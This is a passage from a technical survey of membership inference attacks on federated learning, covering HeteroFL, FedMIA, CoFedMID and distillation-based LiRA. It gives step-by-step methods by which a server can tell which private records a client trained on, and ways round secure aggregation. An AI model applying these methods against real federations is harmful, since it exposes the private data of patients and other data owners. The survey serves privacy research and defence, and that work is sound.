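| All clients large | 78.5% | 0.527 | 45.0% | 0.539 | 87.5% | 0.552 |
| All clients small | 68.8% | 0.516 | 33.9% | 0.521 | 84.2% | 0.540 |
| Mixed, HeteroFL | 69.2% | 0.523 | 32.5% | 0.534 | 82.6% | 0.555 |
| Mixed, four fixed blocks | 68.1% | 0.518 | 31.7% | 0.523 | 81.8% | 0.547 |
| Mixed, Federated Dropout | 40.6% | 0.510 | 12.9% | 0.517 | 44.1% | 0.533 |

Across the nine schemes with two large clients, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.508 to 0.523 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.516 to 0.534 on CIFAR-100. Compared with HeteroFL, Federated Dropout lowered the AUC on CIFAR-10 by 0.013 and average client accuracy by almost 29 percentage points. The server's model was only slightly less accurate, at 76.3% instead of 77.8%. If the two large clients were about as accurate as the server, the eight small ones would have averaged about 32%.

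Changing the random selection of channels every round caused this loss. When all small clients instead kept one random set of channels throughout training, client accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.0% and the AUC was 0.522, almost the same as with HeteroFL. The choice of channels also matters less when fewer clients have small models. With eight large clients, the nine schemes' AUCs on CIFAR-10 were between 0.524 and 0.531.

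### How much can results this close to chance show?

Differences of about 0.01 between schemes are hard to interpret when the AUCs are this close to 0.5, especially with only three runs each. Still, HeteroFL's AUC was higher than Federated Dropout's on all three datasets, so the direction of that difference is probably real. In a separate test of Federated Dropout, the loss attack's advantage averaged 2.3 percentage points across clients, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

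Averaging over attacks also understates the risk, since an attacker would use the best one available. Against HeteroFL on CIFAR-10, the loss-trajectory attack had an AUC of 0.533 and LiRA had 0.511.

None of the attacks could confidently identify members on CIFAR-10. At an FPR of 0.1%, where guessing finds 0.1% of members, they found between 0.06% and 0.16%. Németh and colleagues chose to report AUC because it ranked the models' vulnerability more consistently across attacks. LiRA's AUCs had correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 with those of the other two attacks, while the correlations for TPR at 0.1% FPR were 0.00 and 0.02.

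If every result at the strict threshold is chance variation around 0.1%, the correlations should be close to zero, so the lack of agreement does not mean that LiRA was finding different vulnerabilities. With 1,000 non-members, a single unusual image can change the result considerably. Sixteen shadow models are also few for LiRA.

These results concern only membership inference. *Breaking Privacy in Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) found that model heterogeneity can expose clients' data in other ways, even under secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

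### Handwriting from different people

FEMNIST is the experiment's only non-IID dataset. It contains handwritten characters in 62 classes and records who wrote each one. Németh and colleagues kept about 165 writers for training and divided them among the ten clients, so a client typically held the handwriting of 16 or 17 people.

HeteroFL did worse here than the federation in which every client trained the small model. Its clients were less accurate, as was its server model (83.2% compared with 84.1%), and the attack's AUC was higher. The AUC was even slightly above that of the all-large federation, although eight of the ten clients had small models. Németh and colleagues suggest that writing styles may correlate with particular classes and clients, but did not test this.

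The way HeteroFL averages weights could also explain the increase. About three quarters of the server's weights lie outside the corner that small clients train. With two large clients, those weights are averages of two contributions instead of ten, so each large client's records may influence them more. The reported figures are averages over all ten clients, so they do not show whether the large ones account for the increase. On CIFAR-10, HeteroFL with eight large clients also had a slightly higher AUC than the all-large federation (0.531 compared with 0.527).

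The higher AUCs on FEMNIST than on CIFAR do not necessarily mean that writers' records leaked more. Németh and colleagues trained on altered copies of the CIFAR images, which tends to reduce overfitting, but did not do this for FEMNIST. The FEMNIST test images also came from writers who did not appear in the training data. If the attacks took their non-members from this test set, as the CIFAR attacks in the 2023 preprint did, part of their success may come from recognising a familiar writer's style rather than from detecting which images were used in training.

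### Do small models leak less, or do the shadow models fit them worse?

The two versions of the paper conflict on how model size affects leakage. The 2023 abstract states that attacks become less effective as models become more complex. But the same preprint proposes smaller client models as a privacy measure, and its results show that the attacker's advantage grows with model size. In the 2025 version, Németh and colleagues state that larger models are more vulnerable, although a caption in the appendix still describes the correlation as negative. The results support the 2025 statement, so the wording in the 2023 abstract appears to be a mistake.

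The lower AUCs for small models could still reflect a worse attack instead of less leakage. The federations with only one model size allow a partial check, because the loss attack does not use shadow models:

| Dataset | Loss attack: large / small | LiRA: large / small | Loss trajectory: large / small |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.526 / 0.518 | 0.518 / 0.508 | 0.536 / 0.522 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.547 / 0.527 | 0.518 / 0.509 | 0.552 / 0.528 |
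| FEMNIST | 0.560 / 0.554 | 0.532 / 0.512 | 0.564 / 0.555 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the loss attack was weaker against the small models. A badly fitting shadow model can't explain this, because the loss attack doesn't use one. The small models probably leaked less, although the attack would also weaken if images varied more in difficulty for the small models than for the large ones.

On FEMNIST, by contrast, the loss attack lost only about a tenth of its margin over guessing when the models became smaller, while LiRA lost more than three fifths. This suggests that LiRA's reference may have fitted the small models worse, but three runs are weak evidence. LiRA also did worse than the loss attack in all these comparisons. A mismatched reference could cause this, but offline LiRA can have a poor AUC even when its shadow models match the target.

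Németh and colleagues used the same shadow models against all the models in an experiment, so the shadow models may have been mismatched to some clients in mixed federations. One set can match the large clients or the small ones, but not both. If they reused the set across clients, shadow models that exclude the first client's records may also have trained on the second client's. Offline LiRA would then treat their scores on the second client's members as scores from models that had never seen those records, making the members look less unusual.

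Research on other models supports the view that size itself affects leakage. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) trained language models of different sizes on the same number of examples, about 8.3 million, with separate reference models for each size. The TPR at fixed FPRs rose steadily with model size. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that the larger of two models had a wider gap between training and test accuracy and was easier to attack.

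In the mixed federations, the clients with the least data were the first to get small models. Németh and colleagues found that clients with less data were easier to attack when all clients trained the same network. Across four model sizes and three datasets, the correlation between the logarithm of a client's dataset size and the loss attack's advantage ranged from −0.54 to −0.90. A small client's limited data may therefore increase its leakage while its small model reduces it, and the average AUC combines the two effects.

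A better experiment would attack both sizes of target with both sizes of shadow model. These invented AUCs show how to read the result:

| | Small shadow models | Large shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| Small target | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Large target | 0.56 | 0.60 |

With matching shadow models, the AUC is 0.60 for the large target and 0.55 for the small one, because the small target leaks less through this score. Mismatch lowers the small target's AUC by another 0.03 when the shadow models are large. An experimenter who trained only large shadow models would see 0.60 and 0.52 and might attribute the whole 0.08 difference to lower leakage.

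To isolate the effect of model size, each client would have to train both sizes on the same records, in otherwise identical federations. The shadow models would need to be trained in a simulated federation with the same cuts and rounds of averaging, because a network trained alone on pooled data may assign different confidences than a client's network of the same size. With 64 shadow models and ten clients, the experimenter would have to simulate 640 clients for each size, which would take a lot of computation. Running the loss attack alongside LiRA would help detect shadow models that are a poor reference for the target. A useful result at an FPR of 0.1% would also require at least 10,000 non-members from the target client's own population.

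### Clients with unrelated architectures

HeteroFL and Federated Dropout change only the width of a network, so the large and small models belong to the same family. Judging by the single-model experiments, a difference in width is a fairly mild mismatch. A federation in which one client trains a convolutional network and another trains a transformer would be a harder test.

Federated distillation lets clients train models of different sizes. In the version that Shi and colleagues study, a client's architecture is hidden even from the server, so the server can't simply choose a matching network for its shadow models. But membership inference tests, even those from 2025 and 2026, rarely use clients with different architectures. *Res-MIA* (2026), for example, tests its attack on a federation in which every client trains a ResNet-18.

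## Using other clients' models as the reference

A server that runs federated averaging can attack a client without training shadow models or collecting auxiliary data. In each round it receives a separate model from every participating client. If no two clients hold the same record, none of the other clients trained on the target client's records in that round, so the server can use their models as "out" models. These models have the target's architecture, started the round from the same parameters and were trained with the same procedure, all of which an outside attacker would have to guess. The shared starting model carries traces of the target's records from earlier rounds, but every client starts from it, so comparing the target's model with the others should largely cancel those traces out.

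The idea of comparing clients came from a slightly different attack. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) introduced a way to find which client owns a record that the server already knows is in some client's training data. The server computes the loss of each client's model on the record and names the client with the lowest loss. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Source Inference Attacks*, argued mathematically that this client is the most probable owner. In their experiments, the server named the right client up to 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The attack worked better when the clients' models were more overfitted, and they attributed this overfitting mainly to non-IID data.

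Source inference always attributes a record to some client, even if no client trained on it. To decide whether the target client trained on the record, the server also needs to know how low a loss must be to suggest membership.

### How FedMIA works

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedMIA*, built a test for this that resembles offline LiRA. The paper appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2025. Their attacker is a server that follows the protocol but keeps every update it receives. To test a record $x$ with label $y$ against a target client, it goes through five steps:

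1. **Reduce each update to one number.** FedMIA-I uses the loss of the client's model on the record. FedMIA-II uses the cosine similarity between the client's update $I_k^t$ in round $t$ and the gradient of the loss on the record, computed with the shared model $\omega^t$:

$$M_k^t = \frac{\langle I_k^t,\ \nabla \ell(\omega^t; x, y)\rangle}{\lVert I_k^t\rVert\ \lVert\nabla \ell(\omega^t; x, y)\rVert}.$$

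2. **Remove outliers.** The server discards any other client whose value is more than three standard deviations above the average of the others, because that client may have trained on the record.
3. **Fit a bell curve.** The remaining values give a mean $\mu^t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma^t$ for clients that did not train on the record.
4. **Apply a one-tailed test.** The server computes the share of this curve that lies below the target's value, $\Lambda^t = \Phi\big((M_{\text{tar}}^t - \mu^t)/\sigma^t\big)$. With losses the direction reverses, since a low loss suggests membership.
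5. **Average over rounds.** The server flags the record if the average of $\Lambda^t$ over all rounds exceeds a threshold.

The cosine similarity is near 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Training on the record moves a client's parameters partly in the direction that lowers the loss on that record, so the similarity tends to be higher for a client that trained on it. The test is one-tailed because the server knows of no client that trained on the record and so cannot fit an "in" distribution.

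As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten clients take part in one round. The nine non-target clients have similarities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.00, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.00. Their mean is 0.01 and their standard deviation is 0.0115, so the outlier limit is 0.045 and none of the nine is removed. The target client's similarity of 0.03 is 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, which gives $\Lambda^t = 0.96$.

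This alone is weak evidence, since another client also scored 0.03. But the next two rounds might give 0.90 and 0.99, for an average of 0.95. If the clients are comparable, a non-member's values will scatter between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Over 300 independent rounds, that average would rarely exceed 0.55. Even a slight effect of training therefore becomes detectable if it recurs in every round, but so does any lasting difference between the target client and the others, which the attacker could mistake for membership.

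Zhu and colleagues also prove that if a record's average score across rounds exceeds the threshold, its score in at least one round does too. This is true of any average and does not limit how many non-members the attack flags.

FedMIA's rule for removing outliers has no effect in a federation of ten clients. The rule removes clients that are more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, but with FedMIA's way of computing the standard deviation, none of $n$ values can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above it. For the nine reference clients the limit is 2.83, and the rule can only remove a client if the federation has at least twelve. Its failure to remove anyone probably did no harm in the experiments. When the clients' datasets don't overlap, another client can own the tested record only if the record is a non-member of the target. Keeping the owner in the reference then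 raises the mean, which makes that non-member look less like a member.

### Results with evenly divided data

Zhu and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-100 and on DermNet, which has images of 23 categories of skin conditions. Each of ten clients held 5,000 CIFAR-100 images or 1,500 DermNet images, divided at random, and trained for 300 rounds. The table gives TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Attack | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | AlexNet, DermNet | ResNet18, DermNet |
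|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Grad-Cosine (similarity) | 7.3% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| Loss-Series (loss over many rounds) | 25.3% | 16.8% | 22.8% | 32.2% |
| Avg-Cosine (similarity averaged over rounds) | 54.7% | 44.0% | 41.0% | 19.9% |
| FedMIA-I (loss, compared with other clients) | 53.8% | 57.4% | 48.2% | 35.6% |
| FedMIA-II (similarity, compared with other clients) | 67.0% | 68.7% | 62.3% | 31.8% |

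With AlexNet on CIFAR-100, FedMIA-II found 66.98% of members, while the best earlier attack, Avg-Cosine, found 54.66%. Both attacks use the same measurement over the same rounds, so comparing with other clients adds roughly 12 points. Averaging over rounds added far more, 47 points over Grad-Cosine. When the attacks used the loss instead, comparing with other clients added 28 points.

FedMIA also outperformed earlier attacks when clients trained an image generator and shared only embeddings, short lists of numbers that control what it generates, though its success rate was much lower. FedMIA-II found 4.5% of members on Tiny ImageNet and 3.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.4% and 1.8% for the best earlier attacks.

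FedMIA grew stronger as Zhu and colleagues raised the number of clients towards 30. A larger federation can help an attacker at the server because it supplies more reference models. Nasr and colleagues found, however, that it hindered an attacker who saw only the averaged model. FedMIA also grew stronger when clients made more passes over their data per round.

*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran the attack on ResNet18 and CIFAR-100, again with ten clients and evenly divided data, and found far fewer members. FedMIA-II found 12.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 68.7% in the original paper, although the AUC fell only from 0.89 to 0.82. FedMIA-I found 4.9%, fewer than the 10.5% found by Loss-Series, which does not compare clients.

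The replication trained for at most 100 rounds and gave the attacker only every tenth one. That leaves about ten rounds to average instead of 300, which could explain much of the gap, but neither paper tests this. FedMIA-II still outperformed the plain average, at 12.4% compared with 6.4%.

### A defence table that contradicts its text

Zhu and colleagues tested six defences: adding noise to updates, zeroing their small values (sparsification), training on blends of images (mixup), training on only part of the data at a time (sampling), training on altered copies of images (augmentation), and combining the last two. They tried each at several strengths and recorded the model's test error and the attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

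They summarised each series by its hypervolume. This is the area between the best trade-offs that the defence achieved and the worst possible outcome, in which the model gets everything wrong and the attacker finds everybody. If the attack found nobody, the hypervolume would equal the model's best accuracy. A smaller hypervolume therefore means a stronger attack. These are the results for AlexNet on CIFAR-100:

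| Defence | Strongest earlier attack | Weakest earlier attack | FedMIA-I | FedMIA-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.304 | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.270 |
| Sparsification | 0.329 | 0.353 | 0.359 | 0.309 |
| Mixup | 0.285 | 0.355 | 0.361 | 0.259 |
| Sampling | 0.337 | 0.349 | 0.337 | 0.333 |
| Augmentation | 0.325 | 0.340 | 0.320 | 0.318 |
| Augmentation and sampling | 0.338 | 0.343 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

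By Zhu and colleagues' own definition of hypervolume, FedMIA-I was the weakest of the six attacks under mixup, noise and sparsification. They nevertheless write that it beat the other attacks under every defence, and cite its hypervolume of 0.3609 under mixup as an example. FedMIA-II was the strongest, or practically tied for strongest, under every defence on AlexNet, but on ResNet18 Grad-Cosine beat it under mixup and sampling.

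The hypervolumes also fit poorly with the undefended results. Grad-Cosine ranks above Avg-Cosine under noise, even though it found far fewer members without a defence and Avg-Cosine's averaging over rounds should cancel some of the noise. Relying on the exact ranking seems unwise.

Augmentation gave the clearest result in the defence tests. On ResNet18, FedMIA-II's hypervolume was 0.30 under noise and 0.57 under augmentation, where all six attacks fell between 0.57 and 0.58. Since the hypervolume can't exceed the accuracy, augmentation must have allowed a more accurate model as well as reducing what attackers could find. Zhu and colleagues still found some leakage under the strongest defence when they preserved the model's performance.

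### Why success rises with label skew

Mismatched clients ought to make a poor reference, yet Zhu and colleagues found that FedMIA became stronger as label skew increased. These are TPRs at an FPR of 0.1% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100:

| Dirichlet parameter | Loss-Series | Avg-Cosine | FedMIA-I | FedMIA-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 25.3% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 67.0% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
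| 1 | 59.6% | 69.0% | 78.6% | 83.1% |
| 0.1 | 96.2% | 94.2% | 99.3% | 98.4% |

In the replication, FedMIA-II's TPR also rose, from 12.6% with an even split to 76.0% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. But attacks based on how fast the target's confidence or loss changes mostly weakened.

Zhu and colleagues explain that inference becomes easier when a client holds only a few classes. If a client has only one class, an attacker can do well by looking only at the record's label, though how well depends on the non-members used in the test. Their non-members were a tenth of the held-out test images and a tenth of the other clients' training images, which for CIFAR-100 makes 1,000 and 4,500. Under heavy skew, most of the 4,500 belong to classes that the target client hardly has, so much of the test measures whether the attack can recognise the client's classes.

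Labels alone can't produce a TPR of 98% at this FPR, though. Suppose the target client holds ten of the hundred classes and no other client has them. About 100 of the held-out images belong to these classes, if the experimenters drew them evenly. A rule that flags every record of the ten classes catches all members, but it also flags about 100 of the 5,500 non-members, an FPR of 1.8%. To reduce the FPR to 0.1%, the attacker would have to drop most flags at random, which would lower the TPR to about 5.5%. If the client held only one such class, the TPR would be about 55%.

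So if the description of the non-members also applies to the skewed experiments, FedMIA must have distinguished members from held-out images of the same classes, which would be real leakage about individual records. Separate false-positive rates for those held-out images and for other clients' records would show whether it did, but neither paper reports these rates broken down by label skew.

The comparison with other clients is also not the main cause of the rise, because Loss-Series, which measures only the target, rose from 25% to 96%, and FedMIA-I's lead over it shrank from 28 points to 3. Skewed clients' members are easier to find over many rounds with or without a reference, possibly because these clients overfit more strongly to a few classes, as Hu and colleagues suggest for source inference.

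### What the attacker still has to assume

Using other clients' models as the reference assumes that clients hold separate records. This assumption fails if two hospitals have treated the same patient and both train on the record. The other hospital's high score then raises the mean and the spread of the reference. In an idealised federation of ten clients, where every client that trained on the record gets the same high score and the rest get zero, the target's $\Lambda^t$ is 0.998 if one other client has the record, 0.97 if two do and 0.87 if four do.

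**FedMIA assumes that clients are comparable.** It estimates how a typical other client's model would score the record, which can differ from how the target's model would have scored it without training on it. With feature skew, as in the example of the hospital with the grainy scanner, the target's own non-members can look like members in every round, and averaging over rounds makes the attacker more confident in the mistake. The attack is then detecting that the record comes from the target's population rather than that the target trained on it. In the experiments in *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), clients' models similarly fitted their own users' movements and generalised poorly to other people's. The FedMIA experiments varied label skew but not feature skew, so they do not test this case.

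Clients also differ in dataset size. A record makes up a larger part of the update from a client with 100 records than from one with 10,000, so its gradient should be easier to detect in the smaller client's update. Cosine similarity corrects for the length of the update but not for the record's share of it.

**Enough clients take part.** Nine reference models are few, given that LiRA keeps improving up to about 64. Even if all clients had the same distribution and their scores were normally distributed, a mean and standard deviation estimated from nine values would be so imprecise that a single-round test meant to flag 1% of non-members would flag about 3.5%. The server can partly compensate by using many rounds, but in ordinary federated averaging it picks only a fraction of the clients each round, so the target client appears in fewer rounds and with fewer others to compare it with.

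**The server sees individual updates.** Another client, who receives only the average, can't carry out the attack at all.

### Clients with different architectures

In FedMIA-II, the server computes the record's gradient on the shared model and takes its cosine similarity with the client's update, so both must cover the same parameters in the same order. A convolutional network and a transformer don't have matching parameters. Under HeteroFL, the server could restrict the record's gradient to the block of weights that a small client trains. Under Federated Dropout, it would have to use a different set of weights for each client and round. The similarities might then vary with the size and choice of the block as well as with membership. Zhu and colleagues did not test either scheme.

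FedMIA-I avoids this problem because it uses the loss, a single number that the server can compute from any model that predicts the same classes. But if the target client trains a large network and the others train small ones, their losses can differ for reasons other than membership, which harms the attack in the same way as a shadow model of the wrong size does.

The server must also be able to run the client's model on the record, which it normally can't do in federated distillation. Hu and colleagues report that source inference also succeeds in FedMD, a federated distillation method whose clients can have different architectures. Shi and colleagues' Co-op LiRA adapts the comparison between clients to membership inference in federated distillation.

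### Hiding individual updates

Secure aggregation hides the individual client updates that FedMIA depends on. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every parameter. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each masked update looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds all the updates, so the server learns only the sum.

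*Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports that an older membership attack on clients' models, tested on CIFAR-10, had a precision of about 70% under plain federated averaging and about 50%, the level of guessing, under secure aggregation. Zhu and colleagues agree that encrypting individual updates blocks FedMIA, but argue that the extra computation and communication hinder its use in practice.

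Secure aggregation has limits even when clients have the resources to run it. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that it defeats earlier attacks that need individual updates, but shows that a server can still recover some information about single clients by disaggregation. If the server knows who took part in each round, it can compare sums over different groups of clients and estimate what one of them contributed. This comparison isn't possible when every client takes part in every round, as in the FedMIA experiments.

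*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) describes attacks in which a malicious server breaks the protocol and learns about individual clients' data as if there were no secure aggregation, however many clients take part. As the title suggests, the server gives clients inconsistent versions of the model. For example, if all clients but the target received parameters that made their updates uninformative, the sum would expose the target's update. Bai and colleagues add that secure aggregation does not prevent attacks on the shared model, which every client still receives.

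### Defending as a group

*United We Defend* proposes a defence for federations in which only some clients want protection. A client that defends itself alone, by training more cautiously than the others, reduces the difference between its members and records from outside the federation. But its model then behaves unlike the other clients' models, which can make its members easier to distinguish from records that the undefended clients trained on.

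In the proposed scheme, CoFedMID, the clients that want protection form a coalition and do three things:

- **Train on fewer classes at a time.** In every round, a coordinator assigns each member of the coalition a subset of the classes. The subsets overlap as little as possible and together cover all classes. On CIFAR-100 they shrink from 50 classes to 20 during training. Most images end up in training about half as often as usual.
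- **Bring back useful records.** To limit the loss of accuracy, each client adds some of the records it left out, choosing those that most improve its model on separate validation data. It penalises overconfident predictions on them.
- **Add noise that cancels.** The members shift some parameters by random amounts whose weighted sum is zero. If two equally weighted clients draw 0.3 and 0.1, each subtracts the average of 0.2, so one adds 0.1 and the other −0.1. The shared model is unaffected.

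With two of ten clients in the CoFedMID coalition, FedMIA-II's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-100 fell from 12.4% to 3.1%, and the shared model lost one percentage point of accuracy. With five clients, the TPR fell to 0.5% and the model lost three points. Some defences that clients apply on their own made the attack more successful. When two clients used gradient sparsification, FedMIA-II identified 20.1% of members. When two clients used differentially private training, it identified only 0.3%, fewer than with CoFedMID, but Loss-Series still identified 15.6%. When all ten used differentially private training, the model lost 16 points of accuracy, compared with four for CoFedMID.

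The defence also held up under label skew, at least by the strict metric. These results are for two defended clients on CIFAR-100:

| Dirichlet parameter | FedMIA-II AUC: undefended / CoFedMID | FedMIA-II TPR at 0.1% FPR: undefended / CoFedMID |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.83 / 0.56 | 12.6% / 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.85 / 0.58 | 26.5% / 3.5% |
| 1 | 0.91 / 0.64 | 58.6% / 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 / 0.66 | 76.0% / 0.2% |

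As skew increases, the AUC under CoFedMID rises while the TPR falls almost to the level of guessing. The attack can still separate members from non-members somewhat on average, but it can no longer identify many members with confidence. Nine-tenths of the non-members came from other clients' training data, so part of the remaining AUC may reflect the client's classes, which the defence does not hide. Loss-Series was harder to stop, and still found 11.6% of the defended clients' members at a parameter of 0.5, down from 49.9%.

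Bai and colleagues also tested a server that knows who is in the coalition. The server averages the members' models to cancel the noise, then attacks the averaged model. FedMIA-II's TPR rose from 0.5% to 5.4% for the coalition of five and from 3.1% to 5.5% for the coalition of two, although the AUCs stayed at 0.56 or below. Bai and colleagues still describe the defence as comparably strong in this case.

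As Bai and colleagues describe the noise, each client adds the same number to all the parameters it perturbs, so a server that knew the scheme might estimate that number from the update and subtract it, without needing the average. They did not test this attack. The scheme also relies on the coordinator and all members of the coalition being honest.

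## Building reference models from the target client's own outputs

FedMIA needs clients' parameters, or at least models that the server can run. In federated distillation the server has neither, because clients share only their models' predictions on a public dataset. Clients can therefore use different architectures, as long as they all predict the same classes. The server can still train imitations of the target client's model on that client's predictions and use them as reference models.

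### How clients learn from each other's predictions

A popular version of federated distillation is FedMD. Shi and colleagues attacked it along with two related schemes, DS-FL and Cronus. A round in any of them goes roughly like this:

1. Each client trains its model on its private records.
2. The server chooses records from the public dataset, and each client returns its model's predictions for them. These are usually logits, the raw class scores that a model converts into probabilities.
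3. The server combines the clients' predictions, for example by averaging them, and sends back the result.
4. Each client trains its model to reproduce the combined predictions.

If three clients give a public picture "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a plain average makes all three train towards 0.6.

The schemes differ in ways that affect the attacks. In FedMD, clients train on the labelled public data before they first train on their own data. DS-FL also works with unlabelled public data. In Cronus, clients send probabilities instead of logits.

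Predictions contain less information than parameters, but they can still expose private data. In *Breaching FedMD*, Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) showed that a server could reconstruct pictures of people's faces from clients' predictions. The attack required the public dataset to include other images of the same people, such as masked or blurred ones. It works because a client's model is more confident on its private pictures than a model that never saw them, and membership inference relies on the same difference.

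### Early attacks relied on data like the target's

In the 2022 attack FD-Leaks, a malicious client uses its own model as the shadow model. The client knows which records it trained on, so it can train an attack classifier on its model's predictions and then apply the classifier to the target model's predictions. Bai and colleagues therefore classify FD-Leaks as shadow training. The attacker needs no additional data, but its own data must resemble the target client's.

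MIA-FedDL (2023) is also an attack by a client, but it trains its shadow models on a separate dataset. *GradDiff* (Wang, Wu and Guan, 2024) introduced an attack that compares gradients, and an active version, GradDrift, in which the attacker modifies the target model to learn more about membership. According to Shi and colleagues, either a client or the server can run GradDiff, and it also needs a shadow dataset.

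Reported accuracies reached 75% for FD-Leaks and 67% for MIA-FedDL on CIFAR-100. GradDiff reached 67% and 79% on CIFAR-10 under two distillation schemes. These figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

Shi and colleagues object that MIA-FedDL and GradDiff need shadow data distributed like the target client's, which neither the server nor another client can easily get when clients' data differ. They therefore left both attacks out of their experiments, so their results don't show how much worse these older attacks perform under label skew.

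They did test the underlying problem, using a CIFAR-10 target and reference models trained on differently distributed data. For each record, they subtracted the references' average probability for the correct class from the target's. The differences did not separate members from non-members. They then trained references on the same mismatched data, but replaced the true labels with the target's predictions. Some members now stood out clearly, while the differences for non-members stayed small. The comparison covers a single example and is shown in plots without error rates. But since the data were mismatched in both cases, it suggests that learning from the target can make up for at least some of the mismatch.

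### Estimating a client's label proportions

The server can also use the predictions to estimate how many records of each class the target client holds. A model trained mostly on cats tends to give "cat" too much probability on every picture. So the server selects a public set $D$ with equal numbers of each class and averages the probabilities that the client's model assigns:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \text{softmax}(z(x)),$$

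where $z(x)$ are the logits and softmax converts them into probabilities. If "cat" gets 0.3 on average, the server estimates that 30% of the client's records are cats.

Shi and colleagues measured the error of this estimate by its KL divergence from the true proportions, averaging each client's estimates over ten rounds. For DS-FL on CIFAR-10, the error was 0.01 at a Dirichlet parameter of 10, 0.10 at 1 and 0.11 at 0.1, compared with 0.42, 0.66 and 1.93 for random guesses. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, since guessing equal shares for all ten classes would give an expected error of only about 0.05 at a parameter of 10 and 0.53 at 1. Those errors are still about five times those of the estimates.

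This removes part of the obstacle that motivated the new attacks. A server with labelled public data could resample it to match the estimated proportions and train ordinary shadow models. Shi and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much distillation adds once the server knows the label proportions. However, resampling would run short of data under heavy skew. In their experiments, the public part of CIFAR-10 had about 1,000 images per class, while an average client had 4,000 images, most of which might come from one or two classes.

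### Co-op LiRA

The simpler of Shi and colleagues' two membership attacks, Co-op LiRA, uses other clients' models as references, much as FedMIA does, but needs only their predictions:

1. The server adds the record it wants to test to the public dataset, and all clients return predictions for it.
2. It estimates every client's label proportions.
3. It keeps the clients whose estimated proportions have a KL divergence below 0.1 from the target client's.
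4. It runs offline LiRA, using the scores from these clients' models as the "out" scores.

The third step rules out most clients even under moderate skew. If each client's proportions over ten classes are an independent Dirichlet draw, the average KL divergence between two clients is 0.9 divided by the Dirichlet parameter. At a parameter of 10, the average is 0.09, just under the limit, so a good share of the clients would fail. At a parameter of 1, the average is 0.9 and hardly any would pass. Shi and colleagues tested Co-op LiRA only at a parameter of 10, and they describe using all nine other clients.

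In that setting, the attack worked well on CIFAR-10. Under FedMD, it found 22.15% of members at a false positive rate of 1% and 6.67% at 0.1%. The server did not have to train any models.

### Students of the target as reference models

When no other client is similar enough, the server can build reference models by distilling the target client's model. In distillation-based LiRA, the server again adds the record under test to the public dataset and collects the target client's predictions. It then trains several student models to reproduce the predictions for every other record, and uses the students' scores on the tested record as the "out" scores. Shi and colleagues trained 32 students per client, each on a random 80% of the public records from that round.

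The public dataset takes the place of auxiliary data here. It needs no labels, and its label proportions don't have to match the client's.

The target's score, as defined earlier, is $s(x) = b(x) + m\,g(x) + \varepsilon$, where $b(x)$ is the baseline and $g(x)$ is what training on the record adds. If a client holds mostly cat pictures, its model leans towards "cat" on public pictures too, and the students learn that bias. Memorising a private picture mainly affects the model's prediction for that picture, and the students never train on that prediction. The students therefore approximate $b(x)$, including the client's label bias, and most of $g(x)$ remains in the difference between the target's score and the students' scores.

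Students do inherit some of the client's memorisation. Shi and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this, and one of their own experiments supports it. They considered clients that refuse to send predictions for some public records, especially those in their own training data. (Withholding only those would reveal which records are members.) The server can instead distil the client's other predictions into a student and attack that. On CIFAR-10 this still found 4.53% of members at an FPR of 1%, while querying the client with noisy copies of the record found 4.23%. Both are well below the 20% to 22% that Co-op LiRA found with direct queries, but above the 1% expected from guessing. If students inherit a share $r$ of the gain, the difference for members shrinks from $g(x)$ to $(1-r)\,g(x)$.

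The spread of the students' scores may also be a poor basis for setting the threshold. It measures how much imitations of one model differ from each other, whereas LiRA requires an estimate of how much the target's score would vary if it were retrained without the record. Because the students share most of their training data, the spread is probably too small, and a threshold set for a 1% FPR would then flag more than 1% of non-members.

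### Results in ten-client federations

Shi and colleagues ran both attacks on ten clients in the first round of training. The non-members came from each dataset's test set and equalled the members in number. These are TPRs at an FPR of 1% and a Dirichlet parameter of 10:

| Dataset | Co-op LiRA, FedMD | Co-op LiRA, DS-FL | Distillation-based, FedMD | Distillation-based, DS-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
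| CIFAR-10 | 22.15% | 21.96% | 20.94% | 35.76% |
| CINIC-10 | 10.97% | 11.23% | 13.83% | 17.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.24% | 1.80% | 3.07% | 1.85% |
| Purchase (shopping) | 5.85% | 4.08% | 1.94% | 5.91% |

Distillation-based LiRA was much stronger under DS-FL than under FedMD on three of the four datasets. Shi and colleagues attribute this to FedMD's training order. Clients first train their models on the public dataset, to which the server has added the records under test, so even the non-members are used in training.

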